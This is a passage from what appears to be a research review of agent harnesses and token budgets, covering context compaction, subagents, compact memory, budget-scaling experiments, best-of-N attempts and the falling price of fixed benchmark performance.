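Deletion was the cheapest method in four of the five setups, and agents using summaries did not consistently solve more issues. With Qwen3-Coder, deletion reduced the average cost per solved issue from $2.42 to $1.11. With Gemini's reasoning switched on, deletion reduced it from $1.39 to $0.66, but the agent solved fewer issues. Combining deletion with summaries cost 7% less than deletion alone.

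Deletion slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, so a long enough run still needs summaries. Each deletion also invalidates the cached prefix from the deleted text onward. Salle and colleagues tested a version that deleted outputs only when this would free at least 20,000 tokens, which keeps the prefix valid for longer. Its PaperBench scores were close to those with summaries alone, so the finding seems to hold for newer models too.

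Xia and colleagues compared several methods on search questions. Averaged over three question sets, the results were:

| Method | Qwen3.5: correct | Qwen3.5: tool calls | GLM-4.7: correct | GLM-4.7: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4% | 16 | 51.8% | 20 |
| Summarise at a length limit | 59.3% | 52 | 60.4% | 47 |
| At the limit, delete all tool outputs but the last | 60.3% | 27 | 59.5% | 31 |
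| Keep tool outputs from the last three turns | 60.1% | 31 | 59.9% | 35 |
| Keep the last three turns and summarise at the limit | 62.9% | 33 | 60.2% | 35 |
| Give subtasks to agents with a fresh context | 64.9% | 44 | 57.5% | 45 |

Deletion again did about as well as summaries, with far fewer tool calls. Unlike in the coding experiment, every method used more calls than the full history, because the agents kept searching instead of giving up. Each call had a shorter prompt, so total tokens probably rose less than the number of calls.

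Some of the gain may therefore come from doing more work. To test this, Xia and colleagues ran agents with and without these methods several times on each question, discarded attempts that ended without a confident answer, and took a majority vote of the rest. With the same number of tool calls, the best context method still did better than the plain agent on two of the three question sets. On the third, where fewer attempts ended that way, the plain agent did as well or better.

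### Notes and task lists

A harness can also save information to files, but this helps only if the agent reads the right file at the right time. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the entire history before each summary and tell the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38% to about 24%. With six runs per setting, that fall could be due to chance.

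A short, organised record may work better than a complete one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divided the work among three roles:

1. A manager keeps a list of requirements, finished files and known facts, and marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can't touch the computer. In each round it chooses one subtask and states how to tell whether it is done.
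2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, with a limit of 30 minutes. The harness then discards its history.
3. An auditor inspects the result with read-only tools, without seeing the executor's history. The manager can mark an entry as completed only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

This repeats for up to 25 rounds. In one network analysis task, the ordinary agent tried the same unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The new harness recorded the failure and which evidence was missing, and later executors found that evidence another way.

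With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the results were:

| Test | Ordinary setup | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76× | 0.69× |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6× (output only) | 1.2× (output only) |

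Only the Terminal-Bench result is a clear gain in both success and efficiency. On WeaveBench, the success rate rose, but so did the number of tokens per completed task, and Ma and colleagues did not give the ordinary agent the same amount of compute. The OSWorld comparison is weaker still. The number of completed tasks rose from three to nine out of 108, while output tokens per task rose from 28,900 to 104,000. The new harness could also use the command line, while the baseline agent could only take one action at a time on the screen.

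The effect on token use also depends on the model. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, the new harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 and cut its tokens per task from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Qwen's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its tokens per task rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction. Their experiments changed the task list, the fresh contexts and the independent checks at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

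### Subtasks in a fresh context

Separate agents can also keep a long search out of the main context. In the last method in the search table, the main agent hands a subtask to a subagent, which starts with a fresh context and returns only a summary. This was the best method for Qwen3.5 but among the worst for GLM-4.7, which did better with simple deletion or summaries. Delegation requires the model to choose suitable subtasks and describe them well, and Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen3.5's greater skill as an agent.

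Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, found a similar pattern. On tasks that required delegation, the two best models, Palmyra X6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed about 85%, while Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 completed 42–45%. The study did not include a comparison without subagents, so these figures measure how well each model delegates but not how much delegation helps.

### Learned compact state

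When an agent often does the same kind of task, a developer can decide in advance what it needs to remember. In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the agent's history with a short block of text that an ordinary program updates after every action. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the block lists the object to find, whether the agent is holding it, where to put it and which places the agent has already checked. The model sees the task, this block, the current observation and the previous step.

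Xie and colleagues also trained a small set of extra weights for each kind of task, first on successful examples and then with reinforcement learning, so the model did not need instructions for the procedure in every prompt. The trained Qwen3-8B needed about 4 to 7 times fewer prompt tokens per turn than an untrained agent that kept the full history. On ALFWorld, for example, the number fell from about 1,310 to 184.

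Tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, help separate the effects of memory and training. An untrained model that saw only the current page and the previous step succeeded 5.6% of the time. Adding the state block raised this to 23.6%, and training the model with the block raised it to 76.8%. When Xie and colleagues trained the model without the block, it succeeded 61.2% of the time. Most of the improvement came from training, but the block added about 16 points to the trained model's success rate.

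Shorter prompts sometimes reduced a task's total token use by a smaller proportion than the prompts themselves had shrunk. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, prompts were about a quarter as long, but total tokens fell only from 42,000 to 18,000 on familiar kinds of task. The average run grew from 13 to 34 steps, partly because the trained agent avoided the invalid actions that can end an attempt early.

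Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, went further and stored the agent's memory as lists of numbers instead of text. One list holds what the agent has established, such as that the laptop isn't on the dresser. Several others represent competing hypotheses, such as that it is on the bed or in a drawer. Each hypothesis has a weight. After every action, the system compares how well the hypotheses predicted the result:

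**evidence for a hypothesis = log of the probability it gave the result − average of that log over all hypotheses**

It uses this evidence to update the hypotheses, then recalculates their weights. The model receives the whole memory as the equivalent of 12 tokens, however long the task has lasted.

Ding and colleagues built the system on Qwen3-8B and compared it with models that saw the full history. The first two tests measure the share of tasks completed, and the other two measure partial progress:

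| Test | LAMB | Qwen3-8B, trained on the tasks | GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | Gemini-3-Flash, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 92.5% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 97.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 83.5% | 40.5% | 16.5% | 72.5% |
| BabyAI | 89.6% | 81.8% | 64.3% | 86.3% |
| Crafter | 58.6% | 6.8% | 18.6% | 50.9% |

LAMB beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times larger, on every test, but the larger model had no training on these tasks. The trained Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison, and LAMB beat it by 8 to 52 points. Gemini-3-Flash did better than LAMB on ALFWorld.

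The savings depend even more on the baseline. LAMB used about 4,000 input tokens per ALFWorld task, compared with 297,000 for the untrained Qwen3-8B with its full history. Part of that gap arises because LAMB succeeded more often and so took fewer steps, an average of 14 compared with 41 for the untrained model. PABU, an earlier system that keeps a compact memory in text, used about 5,000 input tokens per task. LAMB used 20% fewer input tokens and 58% fewer output tokens than PABU.

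### Harness comparisons with the same model

Commercial harnesses combine many of these methods, and several researchers have run the same model in different harnesses to measure the overall effect. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran these combinations unchanged, because an agent's results vary between runs.

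No harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. Where the data were precise enough to limit how far success rates could differ, the limit was 2 to 5 percentage points. Some pairs were exceptions; for example, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Cost differences ranged from less than 10% to a factor of three or four.

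Other comparisons also found larger differences in cost than in success. On 100 tasks, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness with only a command line was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used private tasks that models could not have seen in training. With Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness. With GPT-5.5, it cost 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. Neither comparison showed a clear difference in success. Arjmandi corrected the costs in an earlier version because the measuring software had misinterpreted the usage records.

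*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task on a sample of 50 tasks, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. On 257 short programming exercises, *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) cut tokens per task from 54,000 to 10,600 with similar success. The whole saving came from input, which fell from 50,400 tokens to 6,800, while output rose slightly. The cost saving would be smaller where the original harness could read most of its input from a cache.

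None of these changes raised success as much as LongHorizon-Harness did on WeaveBench. This may be because most ordinary harnesses run similar loops, while LongHorizon-Harness adds independent checks and further attempts. WeaveBench tasks are also long enough for an agent to lose track of its progress.

It is unclear whether weaker or stronger models benefit more from a good harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. Ali and colleagues found that the models with the highest scores in their old harness gained the most from the new one, but tested only six models.

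### Savings in products and real projects

Ali and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, compared its new harness with its previous one. Over 22 tasks and six models, the average cost per task fell by 41%, from $0.21 to $0.12, and the share of tasks completed went from 78% to 81%. Costs fell by at least a third for every model, so the saving on these tasks is probably real.

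The result may not apply to long projects, because the tasks took a median of 48 seconds and an average of 14,200 tokens with the old harness, which resent a system prompt of about 49 KB with every call. The reported dollar amounts are also hard to reconcile with the token counts. They imply an average price of about $15 per million tokens, nearly twice the input price of Claude Fable 5.2, even though the six models included low-cost and open ones.

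Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reports a much smaller saving from changes it tested on its own users. Katz, O'Keefe and Yee (2026) say in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that the company cut its system prompt by about 66%. It also made better use of caching and stopped sending full descriptions of rarely used tools with every request, which cut the tokens for built-in tool descriptions by 60%. These and other changes reduced users' token costs by 7%, with no reported loss of quality. Cutting one part of the prompt by more than half can therefore have a small effect on the total bill. Cursor relies on live tests because benchmarks often consist of hard problems rather than the usual mix of requests.

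The gains in success from compact memory may be harder to transfer to other tasks than the savings. In ALFWorld and WebShop, a developer can list in advance the few facts worth tracking. In a software project, it is often unclear which details will matter later. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the tracking program and training rewards for WebShop, the trained agent succeeded 65.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the hand-designed version. LAMB's training also needed the true state of the simulated world, and this kind of information is rarely available in real projects.

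Salle and colleagues argue that even realistic benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because the goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is saved on disk. Real users add instructions as they go, and these may exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

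Chen and colleagues' results also varied widely by type of work. After compaction, agents completed an average of 74% of coding tasks, 43% of search tasks and 32% of office tasks across the 12 models that wrote summaries. The coding runs averaged 8,800 tokens, while the office runs averaged 123,000. But there were only 25 office tasks, and a different agent carried them out, so length may not be the main reason for the gap.

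## Experiments that vary the token budget

Harness experiments change how a model uses its tokens. To isolate the effect of the number of tokens, researchers can keep the model and harness fixed and vary the token budget, the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI did this in June 2026 with 12 models and seven benchmarks.

Six of the models attempted all five main benchmarks. They were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. On Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, the agents could run commands and code. They had no tools on the other two benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that test expert knowledge in many subjects, and HealthBench consists of medical conversations. For two sets of cybersecurity tasks, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier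 AISI results from up to ten models.

The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity tasks. They count everything the model reads, including history it has read before, so the 100-call run in the earlier example used about 10 million tokens. The harness compacted the context when it reached 130,000 tokens.

After each submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try something different, up to 999 times. In one condition, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other, it reported only that it had saved the answer. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition. To prevent loops, the harness also ended a run when another model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

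### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The value of a larger budget varied greatly between benchmarks. The first gain below is the average over models and both conditions. The last column converts it to a gain per tenfold increase in budget:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
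| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench rose by only about a point, but its token budget increased by just 37%. They were still rising almost as fast as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench had much less left to gain.

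For the two software benchmarks, the table uses the highest of the usual limits. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that stricter limits stop Terminal-Bench runs at about 1 million tokens and SWE-bench Pro runs at about half a million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. It also reports that larger budgets lengthen estimated time horizons, especially for newer models.

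The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 12 problems. The gain amounts to between one and two extra problems per model, and it varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents gained 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The usual limits for that benchmark and HealthBench count only output tokens, while the tested budgets also count input tokens, so the real budget increases were smaller than they appear in the table.

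Many runs stopped well before using their full budget. Without feedback, 92–100% of runs on every main benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs used all their tokens. An even larger budget would therefore have made little difference on most benchmarks in this harness, though some of the runs the harness stopped might have found a new approach later.

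HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for every model. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may mainly test knowledge, but they can't rule out that the harness or the grading limited the scores. AISI observes that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

Readers usually can't tell where a published score falls on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues found no stated token budget in 42 of the 61 sources they reviewed that describe tests on these benchmarks.

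### How newer models improved

At the largest budget, newer models scored higher than older ones on most benchmarks. Since all the models had the same token limits, larger budgets can't be the whole reason for their progress. To see where the improvement came from, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how reach, reliability and token use changed from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty. Converted to points and percentages, their estimates are:

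| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per successful run | Output tokens, shared tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% | −60% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% | −39% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% | −22% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change | Too few tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change | No clear change |
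| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% | −37% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and token use on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. Those gains were the most consistent across benchmarks, but not always the largest. On the short cybersecurity tasks, the newest model needed a quarter as many output tokens per successful run. Reliability there could have risen by a factor of at most about 1.5, because a task had to be solved in two of five attempts to count as within reach. For those tasks, the token saving probably reduced the cost of a success more than the improved reliability did.

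The FrontierMath figures are again based on 12 problems, which are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Comparing models' average token use on only the tasks each one solved creates a selection problem, because the models may have solved different tasks. Suppose an old model solves ten easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A new model solves the same ten with 50,000 tokens each, and also solves ten hard tasks with 400,000 each. The new model uses half as many tokens on every task the old model could solve, but it averages 225,000 tokens per solved task, compared with the old model's 100,000.

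McFadyen and colleagues reduced this problem by allowing each task its own typical token count. They also repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model could solve, and the last column of the table shows the results. This left 71 of 100 tasks on SWE-bench Pro and 50 of 86 on Terminal-Bench, but only 22 of 100 on HealthBench. Newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks, so the savings do not come from a change in the mix of tasks.

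The check covers only tasks that even the weakest model could solve, so it can't show how efficiency changed on harder work. The measure also leaves out input tokens and failed runs, so a model that uses half as many output tokens on successful runs may not cost half as much to use.

### Credit for any correct answer

Giving a run credit for any correct submission overstates the performance many users would see. Scoring the best submission instead of the first added 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 each on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

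Some of this gain depends on information a user may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. Even the smaller gain may have little use, because someone still has to work out which submission to trust.

How much this matters depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, agents tended to keep a correct solution once they had found it, but on HealthBench they often reached a good answer and then moved to a worse one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a model choose among the submissions. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the credit that agents would lose if only their first or last submission counted.

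Feedback on correctness is realistic for software with good tests or for formal proofs, which a computer can check. It is less realistic for the open questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain without feedback is the better guide but is probably still too high. However, the harness was deliberately simple, so agents with better tools or search methods could gain more from a large budget.

### Budgets of 100 million tokens and more

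Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. In March 2026, Folkerts and colleagues at AISI described a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The score is the share of steps completed. No model in AISI's tests finished all 32 with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Three of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis were still improving at the maximum budget of 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps. These results come from a single task, The Last Ones, with five runs per model, so they can't show how many other long tasks would respond in the same way. About 8% of AISI's 71 shorter cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million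 tokens or more.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, allows far larger budgets. The agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, with documentation and some example tests. It must write a program that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, and a solution must pass every test, hidden or visible. The agent can check its work against the visible tests as it goes.

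Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't strictly count as solutions, but they covered essentially everything the program does. Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped this run after about 4% of its spending.

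One of the longer runs, an attempt at a particularly large program, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Most tasks in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that previous models could not.

The model mattered as well as the budget. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode researchers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Most of the original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation isn't the main explanation for their success, though Epoch AI can't rule out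 that it helped.

### One long run or several short ones

A model can use the same token budget for one long attempt or several shorter ones. An early study, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), found large gains from repeated attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts per issue, it solved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

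If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 18 attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The actual share rose much more slowly, which means that many issues were close to or beyond the limit of what the model could do, however often it tried.

Those extra attempts also used extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues asked what happens when the total budget stays the same. They reanalysed their runs to compare one attempt that uses the whole budget with ten that each use a tenth of it, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task:

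| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Splitting the budget into ten attempts gave better results on every benchmark at the largest budget, but on the first three it helped only near that limit. Each short attempt needs enough tokens to make real progress, which was about 2 to 3 million on SWE-bench Pro. A question without tools takes far fewer, so splitting helped at smaller budgets.

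The reported gain on HealthBench is probably too large. The model that graded the answers often disagreed with two stronger models, typically by about 0.24 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Choosing the best of ten grades favours answers that were graded too high by chance. These errors would cancel out in an average if, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, they go in both directions about equally often. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check, so false passes can't explain the gain there.

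Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for long runs. Its agents had 12 or 24 hours to improve the software that trains and runs AI models, and could keep submitting better versions. On six of the 25 tasks, the paper compared one full-length run with the best of two or four shorter runs that together used the same total chip time. Across GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the long run won nine of the 12 comparisons.

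Nine wins out of 12 is weak evidence by itself, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine about 15% of the time. Task size seems to explain much of the difference. The best of four short runs averaged 103% of the long run's score on individual calculations, 97% on larger components, and 77% on complete training or serving systems. The long run won all four comparisons on complete systems. Results also varied by model, with Astra doing better with the long run on all six tasks and Claude on only three.

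Long runs can also improve after they seem to have stalled. Hu and colleagues ran six models on all 25 tasks, and 135 of the 150 runs found a better solution in the second half. The median of these gains was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the model reached a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without improving.

These late gains can change which model looks best. Astra led the overall ranking after a quarter of the time, but Claude led from the halfway point. Agents were also bad at judging when they had finished. When one tried to stop early, the harness told it to continue. In three such cases that Hu and colleagues examined, the score then rose by 7–25%.

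### Teams of agents

Several agents can also work on the same task and share what they learn. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, from writing fast code for chips to formalising a mathematical proof. It compared three ways to use 100 agents for 12 hours each: 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, or ten separate teams of ten. Each team member had its own workspace and could post notes on a shared forum. In every case, automatic scoring selected the best result.

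The ten teams beat the 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. They also beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried that setup. The largest gain over lone agents was on the mathematical proof, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

Sharing lets a whole team build on one member's discovery. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. But in a large team, this copying leads all the agents towards one approach, while separate teams can keep exploring different ones. On three tasks, teams with a manager agent that assigned all the work did worse than both ordinary teams and agents working alone.

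Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so the "best of ten teams" result is close to a single observation. The wins across many different tasks are better evidence than the size of the gain on any one task.

### When more attempts are worth the cost

A simple formula helps explain why the best method differs between tasks. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts has an average score of:

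**μ + σ × *a*ₙ**

The factor *a*ₙ depends only on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Going from one attempt to ten therefore helps more than going from ten to 100. A higher mean adds the same amount at any budget, but extra attempts help only if their results vary.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents classified the nodes of a network. Lone agents averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8), while teams of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). The formula predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams, a gain of 13%. The measured gain was 17%. The formula predicted the better method in nine of the 12 tasks. It worked poorly where many attempts failed or reached the maximum score, because the results then didn't follow a bell curve.

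The formula also shows when one long run should beat several short ones. The better of two short runs scores 0.56σ higher on average than a single short run, so a run of twice the length is better only if the extra time raises the average score by more than that. On the network task, this threshold is about 6.6 points, but extending a lone agent's run from 6 to 12 hours raised its average by only 0.7. Extra time can help much more on a large system like those in *Infrathon*, where a short run may end before the agent has built anything worth improving.

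This fits the finding that stronger models gain less from repeated attempts. GPT-5.6-sol scored well on Wang and colleagues' tasks, but its results varied so little that further runs added almost nothing. Teams of the smaller Qwen model outperformed five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same cost. But Qwen's cost was calculated from chip time and GPT-5.6-sol's from its token price, which probably includes a profit margin.

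All of this assumes a reliable way to pick the best attempt. If a check wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability *f*, the chance that it accepts at least one of *N* bad answers is:

**1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ**

With a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that at least one bad answer passes is about 10% for ten bad answers and 63% for 100. More attempts give the check more chances to pass a wrong answer, which matters most on hard tasks where nearly every answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues used the same formula to test their results on Humanity's Last Exam. The grader's false-pass rate was about 0.05%, so ten attempts would produce a false success at most 0.5% of the time.

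Without an automatic check, someone has to compare the results, and reading ten long reports may take more effort than the extra attempts are worth. A majority vote can replace the check only when answers are short enough to match exactly. A single long run leaves only one result, so no one has to choose, but the agent still needs some way to detect its own mistakes.

### The cost of finishing a task

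With extra tokens, an agent may get through more of a task but still not finish it. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, measures this on 108 desktop jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The jobs have an average of 27 checkpoints that earn partial credit, but a job counts as completed only if the agent meets the whole request.

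The three strongest models had these results at their highest reasoning settings, with several actions allowed per step. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the completion rate gives the last column:

| Model | Output tokens per task | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37,100 | 49.5% | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
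| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | 48.9% | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | 54.8% | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |

Earning partial credit took fewer tokens than completing tasks. GPT-5.5 earned about half of the available credit with 37,100 output tokens. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens and earned only 5 more points of partial credit, but its share of completed tasks was more than 1.5 times as high.

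Each further point of completion took many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 2,900 output tokens for each of its 13 points. Opus 4.7 used about 22,000 more tokens for each point it gained over GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 used about 31,000 more for each point it gained over Opus 4.7. This rise began when the models were completing only about a fifth of the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how many tokens they would need to complete nearly all of them.

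The pattern is different when measured in dollars. Going from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 cost about $1.60 per extra point, less than GPT-5.5's average of $2. Going from there to Opus 4.8 cost about $16 per extra point. Because these are three different models, the figures don't show what any one of them would gain from a larger budget.

Agents often failed because they forgot a requirement, missed information that arrived during the task, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. Much of the additional work may therefore have gone into steps that could not fix these problems. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 steps to 500 left its completion rate almost unchanged, and it used an average of only 95 steps under the higher limit.

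## Price records for a fixed level of performance

Completing more of the OSWorld jobs required more expensive models. But once a model can do a job, the price of doing it tends to fall, and several researchers have tracked how fast.

They choose a benchmark score, work out what each model costs to run at that score, and record the cheapest option at each date:

**price at date *t* = lowest cost of reaching score *s* with any model available by *t***

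Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these prices gives a yearly rate of change. If the price goes from $1 to $0.20 in one year and to $0.04 in the next, it is falling by a factor of five per year. A price record can start only once a model has reached the score, so it gives no information about the cost of doing something for the first time.

### Five to ten times cheaper per year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests and multiplied it by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of following one score at a time, they fitted all scores together:

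**log(cost of the benchmark run) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × time**

The term *c* gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it. The results were:

| Benchmark | Models | Times cheaper per year | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
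| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Open only | 4.6 | 2.2–9.6 | 35 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | All | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Open only | 4.7 | 1.9–11.3 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | All | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance as a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The evidence is much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to an agent's ordinary work, because the interval around that estimate includes a price rise.

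The rate of price decline also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold per year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold per year.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

A price can fall because models and software improve, because chips improve, or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes by division. On GPQA Diamond, the steps are:

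1. Start with the rate for all models, 5.3.
2. Replace it with the rate for open models, 4.6. Anyone with the chips can serve an open model, so competition should already hold its price close to cost. The ratio of the two rates, about 1.15, is the part they attribute to growing competition.
3. Remove the improvement in chips, which they put at 30% per year. This leaves 3.2.

They call the remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. The same steps on Mock AIME reduce the rate from 11.7 to 4.7 and then to 3.3. The two benchmarks give similar estimates for algorithmic progress but different ones for competition, 2.5 on Mock AIME and 1.15 on the other. The intervals for open models and all models overlap on both benchmarks, so it is uncertain how much competition contributed.

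The hardware step contains a small inconsistency that hardly affects the result. Gundlach and colleagues multiply by 0.7, as if the cost of the same computation fell by 30% per year. Their source reports that performance per dollar rose by 30%, so dividing by 1.3 would be consistent and leaves 3.5 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the improvement since 2023 at 49% per year, which would leave 3.1.

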